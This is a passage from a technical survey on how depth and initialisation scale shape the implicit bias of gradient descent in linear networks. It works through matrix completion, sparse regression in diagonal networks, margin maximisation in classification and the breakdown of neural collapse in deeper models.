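The example also works when w_22 is not exactly zero. If w_22 is 0.1, the nuclear norm is lowest at x = 0.1, and the only rank-one completion has x = 10. A network that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with x of at least 10. The conflict between norm and rank shrinks as w_22 moves away from zero.

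Razin and Cohen's argument rules out norms as an explanation at every depth from two layers upwards. It does not explain what further layers add, because the sign of the determinant is conserved in the same way at all these depths. In their experiments, the missing entry grew more reliably with depth, and the largest change came between two and three layers.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) proposed a description based on rank rather than a norm. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, they proved that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow on two layers with vanishingly small starting weights follows a greedy procedure. This procedure starts at the zero matrix, adds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and minimises the loss over matrices of rank one. If some error remains, it adds a second direction, and so on until the matrix fits the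 data. They used this result to construct further counterexamples to the nuclear norm conjecture. Deeper networks follow a similar procedure but do not need such small starting weights.

A greedy search often comes close to the lowest possible rank, but it isn't guaranteed to reach it. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models* (Bai, 2024) shows a two-layer network passing through the best solution of each rank in turn, with the loss falling in steps. In one matrix completion problem, large starting weights led to a rank-4 matrix and small ones to a rank-3 matrix.

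### What the third layer adds

Smaller starting weights can make a two-layer network behave more like a deeper one, but in some problems they are not enough. Suppose that the two diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are both 1 and the other two are missing. With two layers, each entry is w_ij = a_i · b_j, where a_i is a row of the last layer and b_j a column of the first. The loss is

½ (1 − a_1 · b_1)² + ½ (1 − a_2 · b_2)².

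The vectors a_1 and b_1 appear only in the first term, and a_2 and b_2 only in the second, so training consists of two separate problems. When the starting weights are small, a_1 and b_1 grow towards the same unit vector, and a_2 and b_2 towards another. The direction of each unit vector depends only on the starting values of its own pair. Both missing entries approach c, the cosine of the angle between the two unit vectors. The singular values are then 1 + |c| and 1 − |c|, so the rank is one only if the unit vectors happen to be parallel or opposite. Shrinking the starting weights does not change these directions. In a wide network, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the result is close to the identity matrix, which has full rank.

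With three layers, each entry becomes a_i^T W_2 b_j. The middle layer W_2 appears in both terms of the loss, so the two problems affect each other. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) identify this coupling as a key mechanism behind the low-rank bias and show that it intensifies with depth. They consider block-diagonal observations, and the simplest case is a known diagonal. Networks with three or more layers are coupled unless they start diagonal, and for a certain family of starting weights the coupling leads to a rank-one solution.

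Arora and colleagues' counterexample falls under the exception for diagonal starts. It ended at rank two at every depth because they started every layer at a multiple of the identity, which removed the coupling. In the growth equation, the two diagonal entries pull equally hard, so only a network of three or more layers increases the ratio between two small singular values.

Simulations on a larger matrix show the same pattern. In *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022), the task is to complete a 20-by-20 matrix from its diagonal alone, which allows any rank from 1 to 20. Training with three layers, the fewest tested, already leads mostly to matrices of low effective rank, and the outcomes for deeper networks concentrate more strongly in the same region. The paper relates this to geometry, since the regions where outcomes concentrate also have a large volume under the metric that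 the layers induce. Chou and colleagues note that nobody yet clearly understands why training would favour such regions.

For two layers, the solution depends on which entries are observed. We can picture each row and each column as a point, with each observed entry linking its row to its column. If only the diagonal is observed, the points form separate pairs. Bai found that two-layer networks tend towards the lowest rank when the links connect all the points, and towards a low nuclear norm when they do not. In the 2-by-2 example, every value of c between −1 and 1 gives the lowest possible nuclear norm, 2, so minimising the norm would not lead to rank one.

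The order of the training data can therefore matter too. Kleinman and colleagues (2024) had found that networks trained first on a few entries of a matrix and then on more recover it less well than networks trained on all of the entries from the start. This is an example of loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn from new data after earlier training. Shin and Yun show that deep networks avoid the problem because of their low-rank bias. Two-layer networks whose first stage of training was uncoupled fail to reach low rank, even if the added entries would have coupled the problem had they been used from the start.

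The 2-by-2 example shows how this happens. Suppose a two-layer network learns the diagonal first and ends at the identity, and we then add w_12 = 1 to the training data. The only rank-one completion now has w_21 = 1. A two-layer network trained on all three entries from very small weights comes close to this completion. But the pretrained network already has large weights pointing in perpendicular directions, so it fits the new entry by adjusting them modestly and leaves w_21 near 0.

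### Recovery at different depths

Arora and colleagues measured the error on missing entries for networks of two, three and four layers on their random 100-by-100 matrices. They varied the number of observed entries in increments of 250, and used a step size of 0.001 and random starting weights with standard deviation 0.001. The three- and four-layer networks were clearly more accurate than the two-layer network when few entries were observed, but all three recovered the matrix well when many were. They saw the same pattern in matrix sensing with random measurements.

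Networks with three and four layers gave indistinguishable results when Arora and colleagues compared them with the nuclear norm. Dividing the scale of the starting weights by two or four lowered the effective rank that two-layer networks reached but had no visible effect on three-layer networks. They suggest that two-layer networks might eventually match three-layer ones, but only from starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

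The survey by Chou and colleagues reports how often gradient flow recovers a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 2 from random measurements. Such a matrix has 400 entries but only 76 degrees of freedom. With two layers, gradient flow needed considerably more than 76 measurements, but fewer than 400. With three or four layers, it needed close to 76, which is about the fewest that could determine the matrix, so a fourth layer could improve little on three.

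The theory is strongest for two layers, which perform worst. Chou and colleagues describe guarantees for gradient descent from small random weights with random measurements. If the true matrix has rank r and its largest singular value is κ times its smallest nonzero one, two layers recover it approximately from about

C κ⁶ r² d

measurements, where C is a constant. The number of degrees of freedom grows only in proportion to r when r is small, and does not depend on κ at all. Researchers don't know whether the extra factors reflect a real weakness of two-layer networks or a limitation of the proof. For three or more layers there is no comparable guarantee.

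In deeper networks, the implicit bias can make an explicit penalty unnecessary. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that a shallow model generalised on low-rank problems only with a nuclear-norm penalty, while deeper linear networks could do so without one. They also found that, without any penalty in the loss, adding depth can lead to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted the training data.

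### Imperfect starts and noisy targets

Most exact results assume balanced layers, and many assume that every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity. Razin and Cohen extended their theory to approximately balanced layers. In their experiments, the missing entry also grew when each layer started with independent random weights, but less strongly than with balanced weights.

Layers that all start at the same multiple α of the identity cannot learn a negative eigenvalue of a fully known symmetric target, just as two equal weights could not reach a target of −1 in the earlier example. Chou and colleagues propose starting the first layer at a smaller multiple, α − β. Its weight along the corresponding eigenvector then reaches zero before the others do and becomes negative, so the product can become negative too. For two layers, the proof allows any β up to about 0.62α. With suitably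 small steps, gradient descent then converges to any symmetric target.

Gradient descent learns the target's larger eigenvalues first, even when the target is fully known. Stopping early therefore gives a low-rank approximation, which could remove noise if the noise accounts for most of the small eigenvalues. Chou and colleagues illustrate this order of learning with two, three and four layers on a dataset of handwritten digits. The transitions from one eigenvalue to the next become sharper as layers are added, which makes it easier to stop between them.

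In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) study how long this low-rank phase lasts and whether it survives noise in the target matrix. When two layers both start at α times the identity, an eigenvalue λ starts to grow rapidly after a time roughly proportional to ln(λ/α²)/λ. For α² = 0.001, this expression is about 2.1 for an eigenvalue of 4 and 6.9 for an eigenvalue of 1, so W is close to rank one for much of the time between the two growth periods. The low-rank phase may not exist if the eigenvalues are too close together.

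Wang and Chou prove that small noise in the target shifts when this phase begins and ends but does not remove it. During the phase, the effective rank of W (its nuclear norm divided by its largest singular value) stays close to that of the best low-rank approximation to the noiseless target. They give explicit conditions for the phase to exist only for two layers, so they leave open whether extra depth makes it more robust to noise.

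## How do depth and the size of the starting weights combine?

For full matrices, no norm describes the solution gradient flow selects in every case. If the weight matrices are diagonal, gradient flow minimises a known penalty at every depth and starting size. Large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and small ones to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually sparse (most coefficients are zero). These limits are the same at every depth of two or more layers. Depth determines how small the starting weights must be for the solution to get near the sparse limit, and the largest change again comes between two and three layers.

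### Lazy and rich training

In a diagonal linear network with one output, each input has its own coefficient, which is a product of L weights. If those weights start equal they stay equal, so the coefficient is u_i^L. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, subtract a second copy, so that

β_i = u_i^L − v_i^L,

and start every u_i and v_i at the same size α. Each coefficient then starts at zero but can move in either direction. Write c = α^L for the starting size of each of the two parts.

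Suppose that L = 2 and a coefficient has to reach 1. Weights that start at 10 need to move by only 0.025, so the coefficient's sensitivity to them hardly changes, and the network trains like a model that is linear in its weights. This is the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime because such a model is equivalent to a kernel method, which uses fixed features. Weights that start at 0.01 must grow a hundredfold, which puts the network in the rich regime, where a coefficient learns faster as its weights grow.

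In the earlier example with one measurement, the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 2. When the starting weights have scale α = 10, a two-layer network ends with coefficients of 0.80 and 0.40, the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. With α = 0.1 it ends with 0.95 and 0.10, and with α = 0.01 it ends with 0.995 and 0.010, close to the sparse fit (1, 0).

The relative sizes of the starting weights in different layers also matter. If a coefficient β is the product uv of two weights, it changes at a rate proportional to u² + v², which equals √(D² + 4β²), where D = v² − u² stays constant during gradient flow. If the weights start at 1 and 0.0001, D is about 1, so this factor only about doubles as β grows to 1. If both start at 0.01, β has the same starting value but D is 0, so the factor grows ten-thousandfold. An imbalance that leads gradient flow to a sharp minimum therefore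 also makes training lazier. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) derives this dependence and reports that balanced starts gave the best results on a task with a sparse solution.

### The penalty and its two limits

For two layers, the penalty follows in a few lines. Let g_i be the slope of the loss with respect to β_i, and G_i its integral over the whole of training. Gradient flow multiplies u_i by e^(−2G_i) and v_i by e^(2G_i), so

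β_i = 2c sinh(−4G_i), or arcsinh(β_i/2c) = −4G_i.

At every moment the slopes g_i form a linear combination of the training inputs, so the numbers −4G_i do too. This is exactly the condition for β to minimise, among all coefficients that fit the data, a sum of penalties whose slope at β_i is arcsinh(β_i/2c).

With three or more layers, the same steps give

β_i = c [(1 − z_i)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + z_i)^(−L/(L−2))],

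where the z_i again form a combination of the training inputs and lie between −1 and 1. The slope of the penalty is now z_i, expressed as a function of β_i.

If c is much larger than the coefficients, both slopes are proportional to β_i, so the penalty is a sum of squares. If c is much smaller, the slope for a coefficient of size b is approximately

ln(b/c) with two layers, and 1 − (c/b)^(1−2/L) with three or more.

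As the scale c of the starting weights shrinks, each unit of a coefficient's magnitude adds nearly the same amount to the penalty, so the penalty becomes proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues found it surprising that this limit does not depend on depth. In contrast, an explicit penalty on the squared weights of an L-layer network would be equivalent to penalising the sum of |β_i|^(2/L) over the coefficients β_i, which favours sparsity more strongly as layers are added.

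Minimising the sum of absolute values is the standard method of compressive sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. It recovers every vector with at most s nonzero coefficients under one condition, which Chou and colleagues call the null space property. The property holds if, for every change to the coefficients that leaves the training predictions the same, the absolute changes to any s coefficients add up to less than those to the rest.

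Whether the network generalises can depend on the regime. With random inputs and r nonzero coefficients out of d, generalising takes on the order of r ln d examples in the sparse limit and on the order of d in the Euclidean limit. Woodworth and colleagues also found that the starting weights must be smaller when the number of examples is closer to the minimum needed.

### How small is small enough?

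With two layers, the logarithm makes the approach to the sparse limit very slow. In that limit, the slope of the penalty should be equal at coefficients of 0.01 and 1. To bring the two slopes within 1 per cent of each other, a two-layer network needs c = 10^−200, which means starting weights of 10^−100. A three-layer network needs c of about 2 × 10^−8, which means starting weights of 0.0027. Halving the tolerance to 0.5 per cent squares the two-layer c to 10^−400 but only divides the three-layer c by about eight.

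Woodworth and colleagues write that the starting weights must be exponentially small in a two-layer network, but only polynomially small in a deeper one, for the implicit penalty to resemble the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They suggest that this difference may explain why depth helped in experiments on matrix factorisation. However, their proof for two layers covers the case where the resemblance must hold for all coefficient vectors at once, and a particular dataset may not need weights nearly that small.

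*Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) measures the distance between the learned coefficients and the sparse solution on a fixed dataset. As c shrinks, this distance falls in proportion to c^(1−ρ) with two layers and to c itself with three or more. ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the data. It is the largest amount by which the total size of the active coefficients can fall for each unit added to the inactive ones while the training predictions stay the same. When ρ is close to 1, some other solutions with the same training predictions have a total coefficient size only slightly larger than the sparse solution's.

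For one training example with input (r, 1) and target r, where r > 1, the sparse solution is (1, 0) and ρ = 1/r. The table, calculated from the formulas above, gives the largest starting size at which the second coefficient ends at 0.01 or less.

| | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1): c | 0.00010 | 0.0019 | 0.0032 | 0.0058 |
| Input (2, 1): each weight | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
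| Input (1.1, 1): c | 1.1 × 10^−22 | 0.000014 | 0.00010 | 0.00053 |
| Input (1.1, 1): each weight | 1.0 × 10^−11 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

When the first input is twice as large as the second, two layers are enough with ordinary small starting weights. When the inputs are nearly equal, a two-layer network needs starting weights too small to be practical, while a three-layer network can still start at 0.024. Adding more layers relaxes the requirement further, but by much less.

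Matt and Stöger's experiments agree with the predicted rates. When they added noise to the labels, ρ was very close to 1, and two-layer networks approached the sparse solution slowly, while deeper ones did better. A ρ near 1 still increases the error of a deeper network. In the three-layer example, the error is roughly c/(1 − ρ)³ for very small c, so as ρ approaches 1 the constant grows but the rate in c stays the same.

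### Coefficients that switch on one after another

The growth equation for singular values also holds for the coefficients of a diagonal network. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, study it in the simplest case, where the data fix a target β* for each coefficient and the coefficients don't affect each other. Apart from a constant that sets the speed of training,

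dβ/dt = β^(2−2/L) (β* − β).

With one layer, all coefficients cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets in the same time. With more layers and small starting weights, the coefficient with the largest target rises first while the others stay near zero. Gissin and colleagues call this incremental learning. By their definition, two coefficients are learned incrementally if the first can nearly reach its target before the second has covered more than a small part of the distance to its own.

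Solving the equation with thresholds of 90 per cent and 10 per cent and targets of 2 and 1 shows that learning is incremental if the coefficients start below 0.00069 with two layers, 0.014 with three and 0.024 with four. For targets of 1.1 and 1, these limits fall to 3.5 × 10^−21, 0.000092 and 0.00067. Gissin and colleagues prove general bounds with the same pattern, which depend exponentially on how close the targets are for two layers and polynomially for more. They extend the two-layer result to gradient descent with finite steps.

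In this model, networks of every depth reach the same solution. As with singular values, the order of learning affects the result only when the data do not determine the coefficients.

### Which coefficient comes next

In real regression problems the coefficients affect each other, because when one grows, it changes the error that drives the others. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole sequence in which the coefficients change in deep diagonal networks, as the starting weights approach zero. Earlier work had described this sequence for two-layer networks, but for deeper ones only from special starting weights.

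Training alternates between long plateaus, where the error is constant, and short bursts of learning. During a plateau, each inactive coefficient progresses towards a threshold at a rate equal to the size of the loss gradient with respect to that coefficient. The first to reach its threshold becomes active. The active coefficients then quickly minimise the loss together, but none can change sign during the burst, because its weights would first have to shrink to their starting size and then go through another plateau. The coefficients that are still inactive keep the progress they have made.

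Zhao and colleagues use a dataset with two examples, (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) with target 1 and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) with target 0. If all thresholds are equal, the procedure runs as follows:

- The first coefficient feels the strongest pull. It switches on and settles at 0.8.
- The third switches on next. The best joint fit would make the first coefficient negative, so the first goes back to zero and the third settles at 1.4.
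- The fourth switches on, and the third and fourth fit the data exactly at 1.43 and −0.20.

This solution has the smallest sum of absolute values, and a purely greedy method that never dropped a coefficient would have missed it.

With two layers, the wait grows like ln(1/s), where s is the scale of the starting weights, and in the limit all thresholds are equal whatever the proportions between the weights. With three layers, the wait grows like 1/s and the threshold depends on those proportions. For a coefficient with starting weights s·a, s·b and s·e, where e is the smallest in size, Zhao and colleagues find that the threshold for growing in the positive direction is the integral of

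1 / (√(x² + a² − e²) √(x² + b² − e²))

from e to infinity. Doubling all three weights halves it.

Deep networks therefore minimise a sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each weighted by that coefficient's threshold. If the first coefficient in the example has half the threshold of the others, the network ends with the first and fourth coefficients at 1 and −0.71. This solution is just as sparse but uses different inputs. Extra depth brings training close to a sparse solution from a reasonable start, but random differences between the starting weights can influence which one.

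Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure with starting weights of 10^−60, and the coefficients went through the predicted values. That experiment used a generalised two-layer model, so it doesn't test their result for deeper networks. They acknowledge that infinitely small weights are impractical.

### Finite steps and random batches

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analyse networks of every depth without assuming infinitely small steps. They prove that gradient descent ends where gradient flow would have ended from slightly different starting weights. This shift in the starting weights is at most proportional to the step size, and its exact value depends on the whole training path.

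The two-layer case shows where the shift comes from. Gradient flow keeps the product u_i v_i at its starting value, c. One step of gradient descent multiplies u_i by 1 − 2ηg_i and v_i by 1 + 2ηg_i, so it multiplies their product by

1 − 4η²g_i².

With η = 0.1 and g_i = 1, the effective starting size falls by 4 per cent in that step. The formula is different with more layers, but the effective starting size still shrinks. It shrinks most for coefficients with large gradients during training, which tend to be the ones that end up nonzero. In a deep network, a smaller starting size means a larger weight in the penalty, so the shift does not directly promote sparsity, as Bartolomaeus and Rauhut point out. They show that the network still comes close to the same sparse vector if the shift is moderate and the data satisfy a stronger null space property.

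The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, with a full proof for non-negative coefficients. In the paper's experiments, with 20 measurements of 100 coefficients, three of them nonzero, the shift grew linearly with the step size. But the step size had an almost negligible effect on how close training came to the smallest weighted sum of absolute values, and the starting size had a far stronger one. The theorem does not describe training at the edge of stability, because the constant step sizes it allows shrink like 1/L² with depth L and stay well below the stability limit.

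### What the diagonal restriction hides

Sparsity here depends on each input having its own chain of weights. In a fully connected linear network with one output, every gradient of the first layer is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the starting weights are vanishingly small, the end-to-end vector is therefore also a linear combination of those inputs, so it is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm at any depth. The low-rank bias of full matrices makes no difference here either, because a matrix with one row has rank at most one.

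In networks with several outputs, low rank is the counterpart of sparsity, but the match is exact only in special cases, such as when the measurement matrices commute. A diagonal network has fixed directions, so it does not capture the rotation of the singular vectors or the coupling that a third layer adds in matrix completion.

The diagonal model also leaves out width. Woodworth and colleagues consider two full layers of width k with independent random weights of size α. The entries of the end-to-end matrix start at about α²√k, because most of the k terms in each sum cancel. The squared length of each row of weights, which governs how fast the matrix can change, is about α²k. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the entries start at about 0.01 but the squared lengths are about 1, so training is far lazier than one would expect from the small end-to-end matrix. They prove that α²k determines the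 regime when the measurement matrices commute, and they found the same transition in matrix completion experiments. Making a network wider without reducing its starting weights can therefore remove the benefit of starting with small weights.

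## What does depth do when the task is classification?

Almost all the results so far use squared error, which training can bring to its minimum at finite weights. The usual losses for classification have no such minimum, so the weights keep growing and training determines only their direction. Fully connected linear networks of every depth end up with the same classifier when there are two classes, but depth changes the classifier when there are convolutional layers or more classes. In the multi-class case, depth biases training towards low rank, as in matrix completion, but here low rank may make generalisation worse.

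### Weights that never stop growing

Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a linear network with one output, f(x) = β · x, whose sign gives the predicted class. The logistic loss on one example is

ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))).

This loss is positive for every finite output and falls towards zero as y f(x) grows. If the data are linearly separable, some β classifies every training example correctly. Doubling that β lowers the loss on every example, and the loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that one therefore has to study whether the direction of the weights converges, rather than the weights themselves. The predicted classes also depend only on the direction of β, because rescaling β by a positive factor does not change the sign of any output.

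The curvature behaves differently too. Consider a network of L equal weights with product p, trained on a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. Once p is large, the loss is close to e^(−p) and

sharpness ≈ L p^(2−2/L) e^(−p).

The factor L p^(2−2/L), which also appears with squared error, grows with p, but the exponential shrinks faster. With three layers, the sharpness peaks at about 0.51 when p is 2.3, then falls to 0.15 at p = 5 and 0.003 at p = 10. Under gradient flow, the same expression gives the growth rate of p, so after a long time t, p is roughly ln t and the sharpness is roughly 1/t, whatever the depth. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions and differ in sharpness only because one trained for longer.

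### The same separator at every depth

Separable data usually allow many separators. For a separator β of length 1, the margin is the smallest value of y β · x over the training examples, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The maximum-margin separator, which a support vector machine finds, makes this distance as large as possible. A single layer trained by gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, because late in training the examples nearest the boundary have by far the largest losses and so dominate the gradient.

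Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, showed that fully connected linear networks of any depth select this same maximum-margin separator if the loss goes to zero and the weights and gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved, without assuming such convergence, that under gradient flow the loss goes to zero, every layer's norm goes to infinity, and β converges in direction to that separator. They assume that training starts with a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of an all-zero network, and that the examples nearest the boundary span the same subspace as the full dataset.

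As in Marion and Chizat's proof for regression, the conservation law keeps all but the largest singular value of each layer below a constant that depends only on the starting weights. In regression, this constant had to be small because the weights stopped growing. In classification, the largest singular value grows without limit, so the others eventually become negligible relative to it, whatever the constant. Each layer approaches a rank-one matrix whose output direction matches the input direction of the next layer.

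The aligned layers then pass a strong signal back to the first layer. Once the part of β perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction exceeds a fixed size, the gradient stops enlarging the corresponding part of W_1. Because W_1 as a whole keeps growing, the perpendicular part's share of it tends to zero.

Networks can take a very long time to approach their limiting behaviour, especially when they are deep. In the one-example network with four layers and starting weights of 1, each weight reaches only about 2.1 after a training time of a million, because the product of the weights grows like ln t and each weight is the fourth root of that product. Imbalances in the starting weights therefore fade slowly, and networks stopped at a realistic time may still differ with depth.

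Ji and Telgarsky prove the same results for gradient descent with finite steps, but only for steps that shrink as the weights grow. If R is the limit on the layers' norms, their step size for the logistic loss is 1/(2.5 L² R^(2L−2)). At R = 3, this is about 0.011 with two layers and 0.00003 with four. Training probably does not need such small steps. The formula makes the step small enough for the highest curvature anywhere in the region where the norms stay below R, but the curvature along the actual path falls late in training.

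### Why convolutional layers change the answer

Among all the weights that achieve a given margin, training with these losses favours those with a small sum of squares. Jacobs and Montúfar summarise the general result, which is that under gradient flow the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising this sum at a fixed margin. The result applies to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, including deep linear networks and ReLU networks without bias terms. We can therefore study the effect of depth by asking how large the sum of squared weights must be to produce a given β.

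In a fully connected network, the smallest possible sum is

L |β|^(2/L),

which the network reaches when every layer has rank one and norm |β|^(1/L). This cost depends on β only through its length. At every depth, the cheapest separator that gives every example y β · x ≥ 1 is therefore the shortest one, which points in the maximum-margin direction.

A convolutional layer slides a filter, a short list of weights, along the input and applies the same weights at every position. Gunasekar and colleagues study linear networks in which every layer but the last is of this kind, with filters as long as the input that wrap around at the ends. Such a network can still compute any β. But convolution acts on each frequency of a signal separately, so each Fourier coefficient of β is a product of L numbers, one from each layer. The network is a diagonal linear network in the frequency domain, and its cost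 is

L (|b_1|^(2/L) + |b_2|^(2/L) + ...),

where the b_i are the Fourier coefficients of β.

The two architectures differ because a fully connected layer can rotate its input, which lets the network represent β with one chain of weights, whichever way β points. A convolutional network needs a separate chain for every frequency in β. The constant signal (½, ½, ½, ½) and the spike (1, 0, 0, 0) both have length 1, so the minimum sum of squared weights needed to represent them is the same in a fully connected network of any given depth. But the constant signal has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, equal to 1, while the spike has four of ½. In a convolutional network, the minimum sum for the spike is therefore twice that for the constant signal with two layers, 2.8 times with four, and nearly four times with very many. Adding layers strengthens the bias towards separators that use few frequencies.

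In classification, the implicit penalty keeps changing with depth and matches the one that explicitly penalising the squared weights would produce. By contrast, for diagonal networks trained with squared error from vanishingly small weights, the penalty is the sum of absolute values at every depth from two layers up.

The theorem is weaker for networks with more than two layers. With two layers, the problem is convex and training reaches the separator with the smallest sum of |b_i|, assuming convergence. With more layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions. There may be many such points, so a deeper network might settle on a separator that is not the sparsest. Filters used in practice are also much shorter than the input, which can change the penalty.

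They suspected that depth would also matter for fully connected networks with several outputs, through a penalty on the singular values of the end-to-end matrix that favours low rank more strongly as layers are added.

### Neural collapse

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study the multi-class case in *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes*. With K classes, a network outputs K scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. The cross-entropy loss converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. As with two classes, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

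Their starting point is neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 in classifiers trained long after they had fitted their training data. The features, which are the inputs to the last layer, become the same for all examples of a class. The class averages of these features, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. The averages for three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those for four form a regular tetrahedron. The weights of the last layer line up with these averages. The averages for K classes span K − 1 dimensions, and the matrix of average logits has K − 1 equal singular values.

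To study this pattern, theorists often use the unconstrained features model. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to place the features anywhere, so it drops those layers and trains the features directly, as if they were weights. In the deep version, the logits are

Z = W_{L−1} ... W_1 H,

where the columns of H are the features of the training examples. This is the same as a deep linear network of L matrices whose inputs are perpendicular to one another, with H as its first layer. (Garrod and colleagues do not count H, so their L is one lower than the L used here.)

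With two weight matrices, neural collapse is the only stable outcome. Earlier studies found that it stops being optimal in deeper models trained with a penalty on the weights, and attributed this to the penalty. Garrod and colleagues show that depth has this effect even without a penalty in the loss.

### When neural collapse stops being the cheapest solution

The argument about the sum of squared weights also works for matrices. The smallest sum that produces the matrix Z is L times the sum of σ_i^(2/L) over the singular values of Z. Suppose there is one example per class and each correct logit must exceed all the others by at least 1. Neural collapse meets this condition with K − 1 singular values of 1, so its smallest sum of squared weights is L(K − 1).

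The proof compares this with an arrangement in which the classes form pairs. The two classes of a pair point in opposite directions, and different pairs are perpendicular. If K is even, this needs only K/2 singular values, but each must be 2. Its cost is L(K/2)2^(2/L), which is lower than that of neural collapse when

2^(2/L) < 2(1 − 1/K).

Neural collapse is not globally optimal for three matrices with at least six classes (L = 2, K ≥ 6 in the paper's indexing), or for four or more matrices with at least four classes (L ≥ 3, K ≥ 4). A similar construction covers odd numbers of classes. The proof compares neural collapse with only one alternative solution, so it does not show that neural collapse is optimal outside these ranges. Even within them, neural collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

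The table compares three arrangements of ten classes. In the last one, the classes are evenly spaced around a circle. The numbers are costs divided by L.

| | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 | L = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse (rank 9) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pairs (rank 5) | 10 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Decagon (rank 2) | 52 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

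Garrod and colleagues explain the advantage of low rank by how much norm survives repeated multiplication. Give every matrix a Frobenius norm of 1. If a matrix has r equal singular values, each is 1/√r. Multiplying L such matrices, with their singular vectors aligned, gives r singular values of r^(−L/2), so the product has norm r^(−(L−1)/2). For neural collapse, r is K − 1. The norm of its logits divided by that of a rank-r alternative is therefore

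(r/(K − 1))^((L−1)/2),

or (r/(K − 1))^(L/2) in the paper's indexing. For ten classes, rank 2 and five matrices (the paper's L = 4), this is (2/9)², or about 0.05. The rank-two solution has logits about 20 times as large for the same weight norms.

The margin, here the gap between the correct logit and the next highest, depends on the angles between classes as well as the norm of the logits. Neighbouring classes are 36 degrees apart on the decagon and 96 degrees apart under neural collapse, so for logits of equal norm the decagon's margin is about 12 times smaller. With five matrices, the decagon's logits are 20 times as large, which makes its margin about 1.6 times that of neural collapse. With four matrices, they are only 9.5 times as large, so neural collapse has the larger margin.

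As L goes to infinity, each nonzero σ_i^(2/L) approaches 1, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank of Z. A rank-one Z cannot separate more than two classes, because its logit vectors are all multiples of one fixed vector and the highest logit is always at that vector's largest or smallest entry. With more than two classes, the optimum therefore has rank two. Garrod and colleagues prove that the classes are then evenly spaced around a circle if the examples of each class share the same features, all features have equal length, and Z is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Models with 11 matrices that reached rank two showed this spacing, although these runs began with a small weight penalty to help them converge.

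### Which solution training reaches

Training may not find the solution with the lower objective value. Garrod and colleagues analyse the path of gradient flow for balanced layers with fixed singular vectors, when K is a power of two. The singular values of the logits then follow the same growth equation as in regression, so with three or more matrices the ratio between unequal singular values tends to grow. The loss gradient is larger for the smaller singular values, which evens them out, but this effect is weak while the logits are small.

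Near neural collapse, the evening-out wins only once the shared singular value exceeds

K(1 − 2/L).

With two matrices this threshold is zero, so neural collapse is stable throughout training. With three matrices and 16 classes the threshold is 5.3, by which point the loss per example has fallen from 2.77 to 0.07. Small differences between the singular values can therefore grow while most of the drop in loss takes place, and the network may be close to a low-rank solution by the time neural collapse becomes stable.

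Garrod and colleagues ran simulations with ten classes and random starting weights, and found that the average effective rank after training fell as they added layers. Results also varied between runs, with one four-matrix model ending at an effective rank of 8.9, close to neural collapse, and another with the same dimensions ending at 4.3.

Width has the opposite effect. In a very wide network with small random weights, the random layers barely distort signals, so the logits start to move almost exactly towards neural collapse. All the singular values grow at nearly the same rate, which leaves few differences for depth to amplify. Wider models ended with higher effective rank. This effect of width may help explain why researchers see neural collapse so often, even though solutions with lower regularised loss exist. Garrod and colleagues suggest that residual connections may also contribute,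 since most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues observed collapse had them.

### Do the low-rank solutions generalise worse?

Low rank helped in matrix completion because the true matrix had low rank, but there is no such reason to prefer it when classifying K equally distinct classes. Garrod and colleagues argue that low-rank solutions are more confident but separate the classes less. Larger logits bring the training loss closer to zero, but rescaling them never changes the predicted class. For logits of the same norm, neural collapse has a larger margin, so they suggest that low-rank solutions may overfit more and generalise worse.

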